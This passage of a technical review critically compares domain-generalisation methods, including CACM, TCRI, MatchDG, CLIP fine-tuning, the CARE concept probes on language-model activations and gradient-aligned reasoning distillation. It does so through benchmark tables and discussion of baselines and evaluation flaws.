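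Accuracy under the wrong constraints was also sensitive to the penalty weight λ. When Kaur and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 100 while requiring independence within each domain but not within each class, accuracy fell below 40%. Since lighting nearly determines the category in training, features unrelated to lighting can contain little information about the category. Under the right constraint, accuracy hardly changed with λ. If this held in general, someone who knew the right constraint could choose a large λ without test data, but the evidence is three values of λ on one dataset.

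### How much of the gain comes from the constraint

Even with the worst of the wrong constraints, CACM beat every other method on the lighting task by at least six points. The other methods used only each image's domain, whereas CACM also used its lighting label. Part of CACM's lead therefore comes from this extra information, whatever constraint it enforces.

To make the comparison fairer, Kaur and colleagues gave the other methods the attribute by using its values to define the domains. On a synthetic dataset with five classes and two inputs, one causal and one spurious, CACM reached 89.3%, and the best of the other methods, V-REx, reached 75.0%. Some methods got worse with the new domains. GroupDRO fell the most, from 79.9% to 65.4%. Kaur and colleagues conclude that attribute values are not sufficient without knowledge of the causal graph.

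However, the result for C-MMD does not fit this explanation. Once the attribute defines the domains, C-MMD compares attribute values within each class, which is a correct constraint for this dataset, but it reached only 67.9%. Its constraint was also correct on the original Waterbirds task, where the background defined the domains from the start. C-MMD and CACM had the same information there and aimed at the same independence, but C-MMD scored 77.0% and CACM 84.5%. The difference must come from their implementations. The training batches may explain it, since C-MMD drew equal numbers of images from both backgrounds and CACM did not use these domains.

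The ablation on Waterbirds with weather appears to contain an error. It lists CACM at 84.5%, its score on the easier task without weather, while the main results give 70.5%. With the attributes supplied, the best other method was DANN at 57.7%, so CACM's lead is about 13 points rather than 27. Mixup reached 64.7% with the original domains, which reduces the lead to about six points. There is no such ablation for Colored MNIST or small NORB, where CACM's lead was largest.

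The image experiments are also a weak test of the claim that the constraint must adapt to the dataset. They contain only independent and causal attributes, and for both, the causal features are independent of the attribute within each class. A fixed class-conditional constraint on the recorded attributes would therefore have been a reasonable choice throughout. Kaur and colleagues tested confounded and selected attributes only on synthetic data. As the theory predicts, the class-conditional constraint did better for causal and selected attributes, and the unconditional one for the confounded attribute.

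Finally, they selected all models using data from the test domain. Training-domain validation favours models that rely on colour, so a user without test data would not get the 70.4% that CACM achieved on Colored MNIST with good settings. IRM scored 50.0% with a standard error of 0.1, so its selected models had probably collapsed to giving every image the same output. Test-domain selection explains this, because a constant output is right half the time, which is more often than a network that relies on colour.

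### The same baselines in different studies

The other methods' scores on Colored MNIST vary widely between studies. The table gives accuracy on the domain with reversed colours in three studies, all of which used test-domain selection for these results.

| Method | Kaur and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Salaudeen and Koyejo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 30.9% | 29.9% | 26.5% |
| GroupDRO | 33.9% | 32.5% | 26.0% |
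| V-REx | 30.3% | 56.3% | 49.7% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 60.2% | 51.0% |
| MMD | 29.7% | 50.7% | – |

Kaur and colleagues searched penalty weights for IRM and V-REx only up to 100, though they describe their search as extensive. Ye and colleagues searched up to 100,000, and half of their random draws were above 100. Both studies used a two-layer network and 20 random trials, repeated three times. ERM and GroupDRO, which have no penalty weight, each scored almost the same in both studies, so a general difference in training is unlikely to explain the 26-point gap for V-REx. The most plausible cause is the difference in the range of penalty weights.

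It does not explain everything, because MMD's two scores also differ by 21 points even though Kaur and colleagues tried larger weights for it than Ye and colleagues did. But the higher score, 50.7%, is so close to chance that it may reflect another collapse.

CACM's lead over V-REx is 40 points in Kaur and colleagues' results, but 14 if we use Ye and colleagues' score for V-REx. Its lead over IRM falls from 20 points to 10, and to less than four if we use the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues originally reported. IRM reached that score without being given the colour of any image. These comparisons across studies are approximate, but they suggest that much of CACM's advantage on this dataset comes from poorly tuned competitors.

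### TCRI: separating causes from effects without attribute labels

Salaudeen and Koyejo's Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI) uses knowledge of the causal graph without needing attribute labels. It assumes that some features cause the label and that the label causes the spurious ones. The two groups are then independent within each class and domain, as shape and colour are in Colored MNIST.

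The method learns two representations, φ for the causes and ψ for the effects, and minimises

(1/K) Σₑ [ α·Rₑ(w∘φ) + (1 − α)·Rₑ(wₑ∘(φ, ψ)) + λ·Ω_IRM + β·Ω_ind ]

The first term trains the classifier w, which uses only φ and is the same in every domain. The second trains a separate classifier wₑ for each domain on both φ and ψ, so that the two representations together retain everything useful for prediction. Ω_IRM is an IRM penalty on φ, and Ω_ind measures the dependence between φ and ψ within each class. Only φ and w are used after training.

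The last term addresses the earlier example in which a model satisfied IRM's condition by using blood pressure but not smoking. If φ contained blood pressure and ψ contained smoking, the two would be dependent among patients with the disease, because the disease is a collider. The penalty therefore pushes both causes into the same representation. Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that, under their assumptions, this condition and IRM's condition together identify all the causal features and no others. They acknowledge that the method can confuse causes and effects if the effects also give an invariant predictor.

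For Ω_ind, they tried a kernel measure of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), and a simpler penalty on covariances. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) uses a similar shortcut, based on the fact that if A and B are independent given D, then

E[ A·(B − E[B | D]) ] = 0

This is easy to compute but can miss a dependence. If A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and B = A², the expression is zero although A determines B.

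TCRI can also select models without test data, by choosing the one with the lowest dependence between φ and ψ on held-out training data. On Colored MNIST, the HSIC version selected this way reached 53.0% on the domain with reversed colours, where the other methods, selected by training-domain accuracy, scored about 10%. On the other two domains it scored 54.7% and 60.1%, compared with about 72% for ERM. Salaudeen and Koyejo take the similar scores across domains as evidence that the model uses general information. But random guessing would also score 50% in every domain, and with a standard error of 2.1, the 53.0% is not clearly better.

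They also rearranged PACS so that the link between artistic style and label reversed between two of the domains. With the covariance penalty, TCRI scored between 62% and 65% on all three test domains, while ERM scored 31%, 43% and 98%. TCRI's worst score was double ERM's, but its score on ordinary photographs was 33 points lower. With HSIC, which had worked better than the covariance penalty on Colored MNIST, TCRI's worst score was only 35%.

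Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, argue that TCRI is unnecessary when the causal features contain all the information about the label, because ERM then suffices. The results of Ahuja and colleagues on linear classification imply that relying on ERM in this case is safe only if the training data also cover the values that the spurious features take in the test domain.

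### Matching inputs that share their causal features

Another kind of knowledge is which inputs show the same thing. Mahajan and colleagues call a set of inputs with the same causal features an object, such as one person photographed from several angles. Their penalty adds up the distances between features over matched pairs from different domains:

Ω_match = Σ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ over pairs (x, x′) that show the same object

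The matching penalty avoids the failure of class-conditional invariance in the counterexample with x₁ = c + α and x₂ = α. For two examples with the same c, x₁ differs by 1 between the training domains, so the penalty penalises x₁ but not x₁ − x₂, which equals c. The penalty also stays useful when a network fits its training data perfectly. On rotated digits, the IRM penalty became very small under ERM alone as the training error approached zero, but the matching penalty did not.

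True pairs are available if someone photographs the same object in several domains or creates altered copies of an image. For other datasets, Mahajan and colleagues propose MatchDG, which assumes that inputs of the same class have more similar causal features than inputs of different classes:

1. Pair images of the same class from different domains at random.
2. Train a network to make the features of paired images similar and those of different classes dissimilar.
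3. Every few epochs, replace each pair with the closest images of the same class in the current features.
4. Train a classifier with the matching penalty on the final pairs.

They tested it on MNIST digits rotated by 0 and 90 degrees, after training on angles in between. They selected models using only the training domains.

| Training angles | ERM | Random pairs within a class | MatchDG | True pairs |
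| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 | 93.0% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| 30, 45 and 60 | 76.2% | 78.3% | 83.6% | 89.7% |
| 30 and 45 | 59.7% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |

True pairs helped most when there were few training domains. With two training domains, MatchDG achieved about half of the gain from true pairs, even though only 29% of its closest matches were the same digit image at another angle. For matches based on ERM's features, the figure was 16%.

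The results on chest X-rays were mixed. Mahajan and colleagues combined three collections and created a shortcut by shifting the images of patients without pneumonia downwards in the training domains. A version of MatchDG that also used altered copies as true pairs raised accuracy from 55.1% to 64.3% on one collection and from 53.4% to 57.6% on another. On the third, it scored 60.6%, below ERM's 60.9% and IRM's 63.3%.

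### When attributes or their relations are unknown

CACM cannot remove the influence of an attribute that nobody recorded. Kaur and colleagues reply that many datasets already record suitable attributes. FMoW gives the year and region of each satellite image, Camelyon17 gives the hospital, and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, gives the demographic groups each comment mentions. They also argue that the relation between an attribute and the label is easier to know than a full causal graph. They classify year and hospital as independent, and region and demographic group as confounded.

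Such judgements can be difficult. In one example from Kaur and colleagues, a model for diagnosing disease from scans relied on the patient's position, because patients lying down were more likely to be ill. The paper calls position a confounded attribute, but severe illness may be why a patient is lying down, which would make position a causal attribute and require a different constraint.

In a test of one such mistake, exchanging the roles of lighting and azimuth on small NORB lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 65.1%, which removed most of the gain over ERM's 64.0%. Selecting settings on test-domain data may have limited the drop, since it can reject those at which a wrong constraint greatly reduces accuracy.

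TCRI and MatchDG require assumptions about the causal graph or about similarity within classes instead of attribute labels. With the trained selector in *OOD-Chameleon*, users don't have to state the relation, but the selector still mostly relies on attribute labels.

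## What invariance penalties do for large pretrained models

Most of the experiments so far started from small networks or from networks pretrained on ImageNet. CLIP and similar models instead learned from web images that include sketches, cartoons and paintings as well as photographs. CLIP can classify a sketch without further training. Perhaps enough varied data teaches a model to ignore style, in which case an invariance penalty would add little. Or perhaps the model has already seen images like those in the usual test domains.

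### Whether web-scale pretraining removes the problem

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) distinguished between these explanations by controlling CLIP's training data. They started with about 200 million captioned images from LAION, a public collection from the web. They labelled 19,000 by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and cartoons) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They wanted 98% precision, so they kept only the clearest cases, 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the standard test sets.

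They then trained the same CLIP architecture from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on natural images. On most rendition test sets, the model trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate as one trained on a random sample of the same size. This ratio was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images, so adding more natural images did not close the gap.

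Removing near-duplicates of the test images from the training data does not solve the problem, because other images in the same style remain. In one training set cleaned this way, at least 6.4% of the images were still renditions.

CLIP does generalise to some extent. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of classes, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But much of CLIP's apparent robustness comes from training on images from the test domains. Domain generalisation therefore remains a problem for large models, although this experiment does not show whether a penalty would help.

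### Fine-tuning CLIP with a domain penalty

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* tests a penalty directly on CLIP. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and measured its average accuracy on 33 other datasets. To make the test domains less familiar, they first tried to make CLIP forget the styles in DomainNet, which was not one of the 33. They trained its image encoder until a classifier could not tell DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing its ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images. Accuracy on DomainNet's clip art fell from 64.3% to 53.0%, and average accuracy on the 33 datasets from 51.1% to 45.5%.

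They then compared ordinary fine-tuning with DANN, which removes domain information from the whole image encoder, and with their own method, CLIP-DCA. CLIP-DCA does the following:

1. It generates 4,096 images in 512 artistic styles, along with descriptions of the styles.
2. It adds a second output to the image encoder, the domain head, and trains it to match each generated image to its style description.
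3. It penalises correlation between the domain head's output and the output used for classification.

The encoder can therefore keep its knowledge of styles, but the final classification should not depend on them. The penalty compares only matching coordinates of the two outputs, so the classification output could still contain style information in other coordinates.

| Fine-tuning after unlearning | On ImageNet | On ImageNet and the captioned images |
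| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 43.6% | 49.0% |
| DANN | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| CLIP-DCA | 48.6% | 52.1% |

Without any fine-tuning, the model scored 45.5%. DANN did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in both cases and when the researchers started from the original CLIP, so the unlearning step does not explain the result. They argue that removing domain information from the encoder makes it lose features that are useful elsewhere. The evidence for this is indirect, since DANN scored only 1.1 to 1.5 points lower and they tested no other penalty from the earlier sections.

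Invariance helped when it applied only to the final classification, so the results do not count against invariance as such. With the captioned images included, training the model to recognise styles without step 3 gave about 49%, no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the penalty raised this to 52.1%.

### When the right label depends on the domain

In some tasks, even the final prediction should depend on the domain. Two people may disagree about whether the same sentence is positive, and two customers with the same opinion may give different star ratings. If each person is a domain, P(Y | X) differs between domains. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) call this posterior drift in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*. They propose domain-informed ERM, which is ordinary training with a description M of the domain as an extra input. M might be an annotator's age and region, or other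 reviews by the same customer.

A model that sees only X cannot have a lower average error than the best predictor for the pooled data, whatever penalty it uses. Zhu and colleagues prove that a model that also sees M can do better by at least

γ · ε / 2

Here γ is the smallest gap in probability between the most likely and second most likely labels, given X and M. ε is the probability that two descriptions, drawn at random for the same input, lead to different best predictions.

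Suppose half of all annotators belong to a group that labels a certain kind of sentence positive 90% of the time, and the other half belong to a group that labels it negative 90% of the time. A model that isn't given the annotator's group can be right at most 50% of the time, while one that is given the group can be right 90% of the time. Here γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.5, so the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 20 percentage points, and the actual improvement is 40.

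Zhu and colleagues tested this on three kinds of data:

| Task | Description of the domain | Pooled ERM | Domain-informed ERM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment labels from individual annotators | Demographic profile | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Star ratings from individual reviewers | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| PACS, with a small CLIP model | Name of the style | 95.0% | 95.4% |
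| PACS, with a large CLIP model | Name of the style | 98.6% | 98.6% |

On the sentiment task, IRM (48.1%), CORAL (48.4%) and GroupDRO (49.1%) all failed to beat pooled ERM. The theory predicts this, because none of the three methods uses the annotator's profile.

However, the 41-point gain may not carry over to new annotators. The profile has 12 entries, including income, politics and living situation, which may be enough to identify a single annotator. If the same people labelled both training and test sentences, the model could have learned their individual habits.

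The review task is a cleaner test because all 1,334 test reviewers were new. The improvement there was only 1.2 points, close to the variation of about 1.1 points between runs of pooled ERM. In published results for a smaller language model on the same data, ERM scored 72.0%, CORAL 71.1%, IRM 70.3% and GroupDRO 70.0%. The penalties did slightly worse than ERM, as one would expect if they discard information about how people differ.

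On PACS, a dog is labelled "dog" in every style, so one classifier can be right in all domains. Domain information therefore helps only if the model is too limited to learn that classifier, which is consistent with the lack of any gain with the large CLIP model.

### The limits of stable features in medical scans

Stable features can also be insufficient when the correct label does not depend on the domain. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, studied segmentation, in which a model marks the outline of an organ or tumour in a three-dimensional scan. They used a frozen network, pretrained on synthetic scans, whose features change little between scanners and types of scan. Call these stable features X_s and the original image X_u. If the image contains any information about the label that the stable features lack, then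 in every domain e

Hₑ(Y | X_s, X_u) < H(Y | X_s)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. A model that uses only X_s therefore cannot match the best model that uses both.

This inequality shows that X_u carries useful information in every domain, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to use that information in a new domain, because the best way to use X_u may differ between domains. The inequality also holds for Colored MNIST, with shape as X_s and colour as X_u, where a model that learns to use colour does worse in the test domain.

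Whether the image helps therefore has to be tested. MaskGen, a method by Diaz and colleagues, gives the model both the image and the stable features, but randomly hides some of these inputs during training. Without this masking, a model may rely on the image alone, since that works well in the training domain. The table shows validation Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true outlines on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column shows the score for the best of three masking rates.

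| Scans and shift | Stable features only | Both, no masking | Both, with masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 64.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 |
| Brain tumours, new MRI sequence | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| Brain vessels, CT to MRI | 51.7 | 49.0 | 52.2 |
| Heart, more severe disease | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| Abdominal MRI, new imaging phase | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
| Prostate, new hospitals | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

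Using both inputs with masking scored highest on all six datasets, beating the stable features alone by 0.5 to 5.9 points. Choosing the masking rate on the same validation data slightly favours the last column. Without masking, adding the image lowered the score on three of the six datasets.

MaskGen also beat a model trained only on images on every dataset when both were scored on separate test data. The score rose from 24.6 to 47.8 for brain vessels and from 83.0 to 84.7 for the prostate. Much of the gain on brain vessels may come from the stable features themselves, so these results support using invariant features, but not using them exclusively. The results also provide little evidence about penalties, because the stable features came from pretraining on synthetic data and not from comparing training domains.

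### Linear probes for concepts in language models

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a language model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. For an activation vector h, the probe predicts that a concept is present with probability σ(w·h + b), where σ is the logistic function. The vector w is a direction in activation space. Researchers use such directions to measure whether a model represents, for example, that a request is harmful.

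Probes can learn shortcuts like any other classifier. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* tests whether invariance penalties prevent this, using three concepts:

- *Grammatical number.* The label is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The domains are simple subjects, such as "The grandfather", and subjects with a relative clause, such as "The grandfather that the father visits".
- *Harmfulness.* The label is whether a prompt is harmful. The domains are direct requests and requests disguised by role-play or similar tricks.
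- *Toxicity.* The label is whether a statement about a group of people is toxic. The domains are eight such groups.

For the first two concepts, the domain matches the label in 95% of the training examples. For instance, most singular subjects are simple and most plural ones have a relative clause. In the reversed test, the domain matches the label in 5% of cases, so a probe that detects only the domain falls from 95% accuracy to 5%. The toxicity task has a milder shift. In training, 65% of the statements concern LGBTQ people, and each of seven tests makes a different group the majority.

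CARE, the method that the paper introduces, splits the probe into a shared direction w₀ and a residual direction v_E for each domain E, at right angles to w₀. It trains both together on the prediction

σ(w₀·h + v_E·h + b)

with w₀ and v_E scaled to length 1. It can also add an IRM, V-REx or GroupDRO penalty on the shared direction. At test time, the shared direction can make predictions on its own, without knowing the domain.

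The table gives accuracy in per cent on the reversed tests for the first two concepts, and the average over the seven tests for toxicity. Each result is an average over 20 runs. The last column shows which penalty the validation procedure selected for CARE.

| Concept | Model and layer | Logistic regression | IRM | V-REx | GroupDRO | CARE, shared direction | Penalty in CARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
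| Number | GPT-2, 10 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 13.2 | 84.5 | GroupDRO |
| Number | GPT-2, 11 | 31.3 | 34.1 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 82.6 | GroupDRO |
| Number | Gemma-2B, 10 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 68.5 | None |
| Number | Ministral-3B, 10 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 79.4 | GroupDRO |
| Harmfulness | Gemma-2B, 10 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.1 | 81.5 | None |
| Harmfulness | Qwen2.5-7B, 10 | 33.6 | 29.5 | 33.2 | 32.6 | 44.5 | V-REx |
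| Harmfulness | Qwen2.5-7B, 15 | 37.2 | 30.7 | 40.8 | 35.7 | 51.5 | GroupDRO |
| Toxicity | GPT-2, 9 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 58.5 | 55.8 | 61.7 | None |
| Toxicity | GPT-2, 11 | 61.1 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 56.4 | 68.4 | GroupDRO |
| Toxicity | Ministral-3B, 10 | 72.6 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 75.1 | 79.0 | V-REx |

Adding a penalty to an ordinary probe made little difference. On the reversed tests, all three penalties left accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, in every model. Their ranking also varied between models. For grammatical number, V-REx did best on GPT-2, GroupDRO on Gemma and IRM on Ministral, although the differences on the last two models were only about two points. In three of the ten settings, plain logistic regression beat all three penalties.

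### Why the penalties miss this shortcut

Much of this failure comes from how the training data were built. A probe that detects only the domain, and assigns a probability of 95% to the label that usually goes with it, has a cross-entropy loss of 0.199 in both domains. The V-REx penalty is therefore zero, and GroupDRO has no worse domain to weight more heavily. The probe's confidence also matches its accuracy in each domain, so the IRM penalty is zero too.

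IRM's full condition doesn't exclude this probe either, because it applies only to feature values that occur in both domains, and here there are none. A class-conditional penalty would detect the shortcut, because the probe's output for plural subjects differs completely between the domains, but none of the methods in the comparison uses one.

A probe that recognised grammatical number would have a lower loss than the shortcut. But only about 30 of the 600 training examples go against the correlation, and a probe with hundreds of weights can memorise those.

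A larger penalty weight does not help if the penalty is zero. On Gemma, validation selected the largest weight in the search, 500, for both IRM and V-REx, and both still scored below 9% on the reversed number test.

### What CARE's advantage depends on

CARE's shared direction was more accurate than all the single-direction penalties in every row of the table. An obvious explanation is that the residuals absorb the shortcut, leaving the shared direction to represent the concept. Consistent with this, adding the residual back on Ministral lowered accuracy on the reversed number test from 79.4% to 6.1%. Training the two parts together also seems to matter. A version that fitted the shared direction first and the residuals afterwards reached only 13.0% on GPT-2 layer 10.

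However, an experiment with corrupted domain labels suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The researchers randomly flipped up to half of the labels, and flipping half leaves no information about the domain. The shared direction still scored at least 72% on Ministral and 83% on GPT-2, while logistic regression scored 7% and 19%. Most of this advantage therefore cannot come from knowing the domains. It may come from other differences in training, such as the fixed length of CARE's directions.

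The penalties are not the main reason CARE outperforms logistic regression. Even without a penalty, CARE was 59 points more accurate on Gemma at detecting grammatical number. Validation selected GroupDRO in five of the ten settings, no penalty in three, V-REx in two and IRM in none. On average, GroupDRO raised the shared direction's validation accuracy from 84.5% to between 89% and 90%, V-REx raised it to about 88%, and IRM lowered it to about 71%.

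These averages do not show which penalty is best at removing shortcuts, because the validation data have the same correlation as the training data. As in DomainBed, a penalty could lower validation accuracy by reducing reliance on the shortcut.

The shared direction also did well on new data. With activations from Gemma, it reached 79.7% on 400 prompts from WildGuard, another collection of harmful and harmless requests, while V-REx reached 66.5%, IRM 66.3%, GroupDRO 65.8% and logistic regression 65.7%. For toxicity, the shared direction was the best method in 11 of 15 combinations of model setting and group left out of training.

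### Gradient alignment in reasoning distillation

Distillation trains a small language model, the student, on worked solutions written by a larger one, the teacher. The student may learn to associate a method with a topic, and then fail when the same reasoning is needed in another field. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) addresses this with a gradient method that shares the abbreviation IGA with the older penalty on gradient variance but works more like a gradual version of AND-mask.

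The teacher rewrites each problem in four fields (mathematics, medicine, law and science) while keeping its logical structure. Each field is a domain. For every weight, the method computes the gradient in each domain, the average ḡ and the variance V, and then replaces the ordinary update ḡ with

ḡ · exp(−τV)

where τ = 0.5. If the four gradients for a weight are all 1, the variance is 0 and the update stays at 1. If they are 3, −1, 3 and −1, the average is still 1 but the variance is 4, so the update shrinks to about 0.14.

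The table gives accuracy on the out-of-distribution part of ARB, a collection of advanced reasoning problems.

| Training method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| ERM | 65.1% |
| IRM | 69.1% |
| V-REx | 69.8% |
| Best other gradient method | 73.2% |
| Rewritten problems, no mask | 75.1% |
| Rewritten problems, with mask | 79.4% |

Most of the improvement over ERM comes from the data. Training on the rewritten problems without the mask beats every baseline and accounts for 10 of the 14.3 points. Averaging the gradients from the four fields is ERM on the pooled problems, so the 65.1% listed for ERM presumably comes from different training data. If the same is true of IRM and V-REx, their scores are not directly comparable with the last two rows.

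The mask adds another 4.3 points, which is the fairest estimate of what gradient alignment contributes. But the mask's effect depends on the scale of the gradients. The student's weight matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, so if the gradient of one matrix had length 1, a typical entry would be about 0.0002, and the mask would differ from 1 by less than a millionth. The mask can therefore make a real difference only if the gradients are much larger than this or are rescaled first.

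The rewritten problems can also leak between the training and test data. When Cheng and colleagues allowed versions of the same problem into both, accuracy on ARB rose to 89.2%. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the split avoids this.
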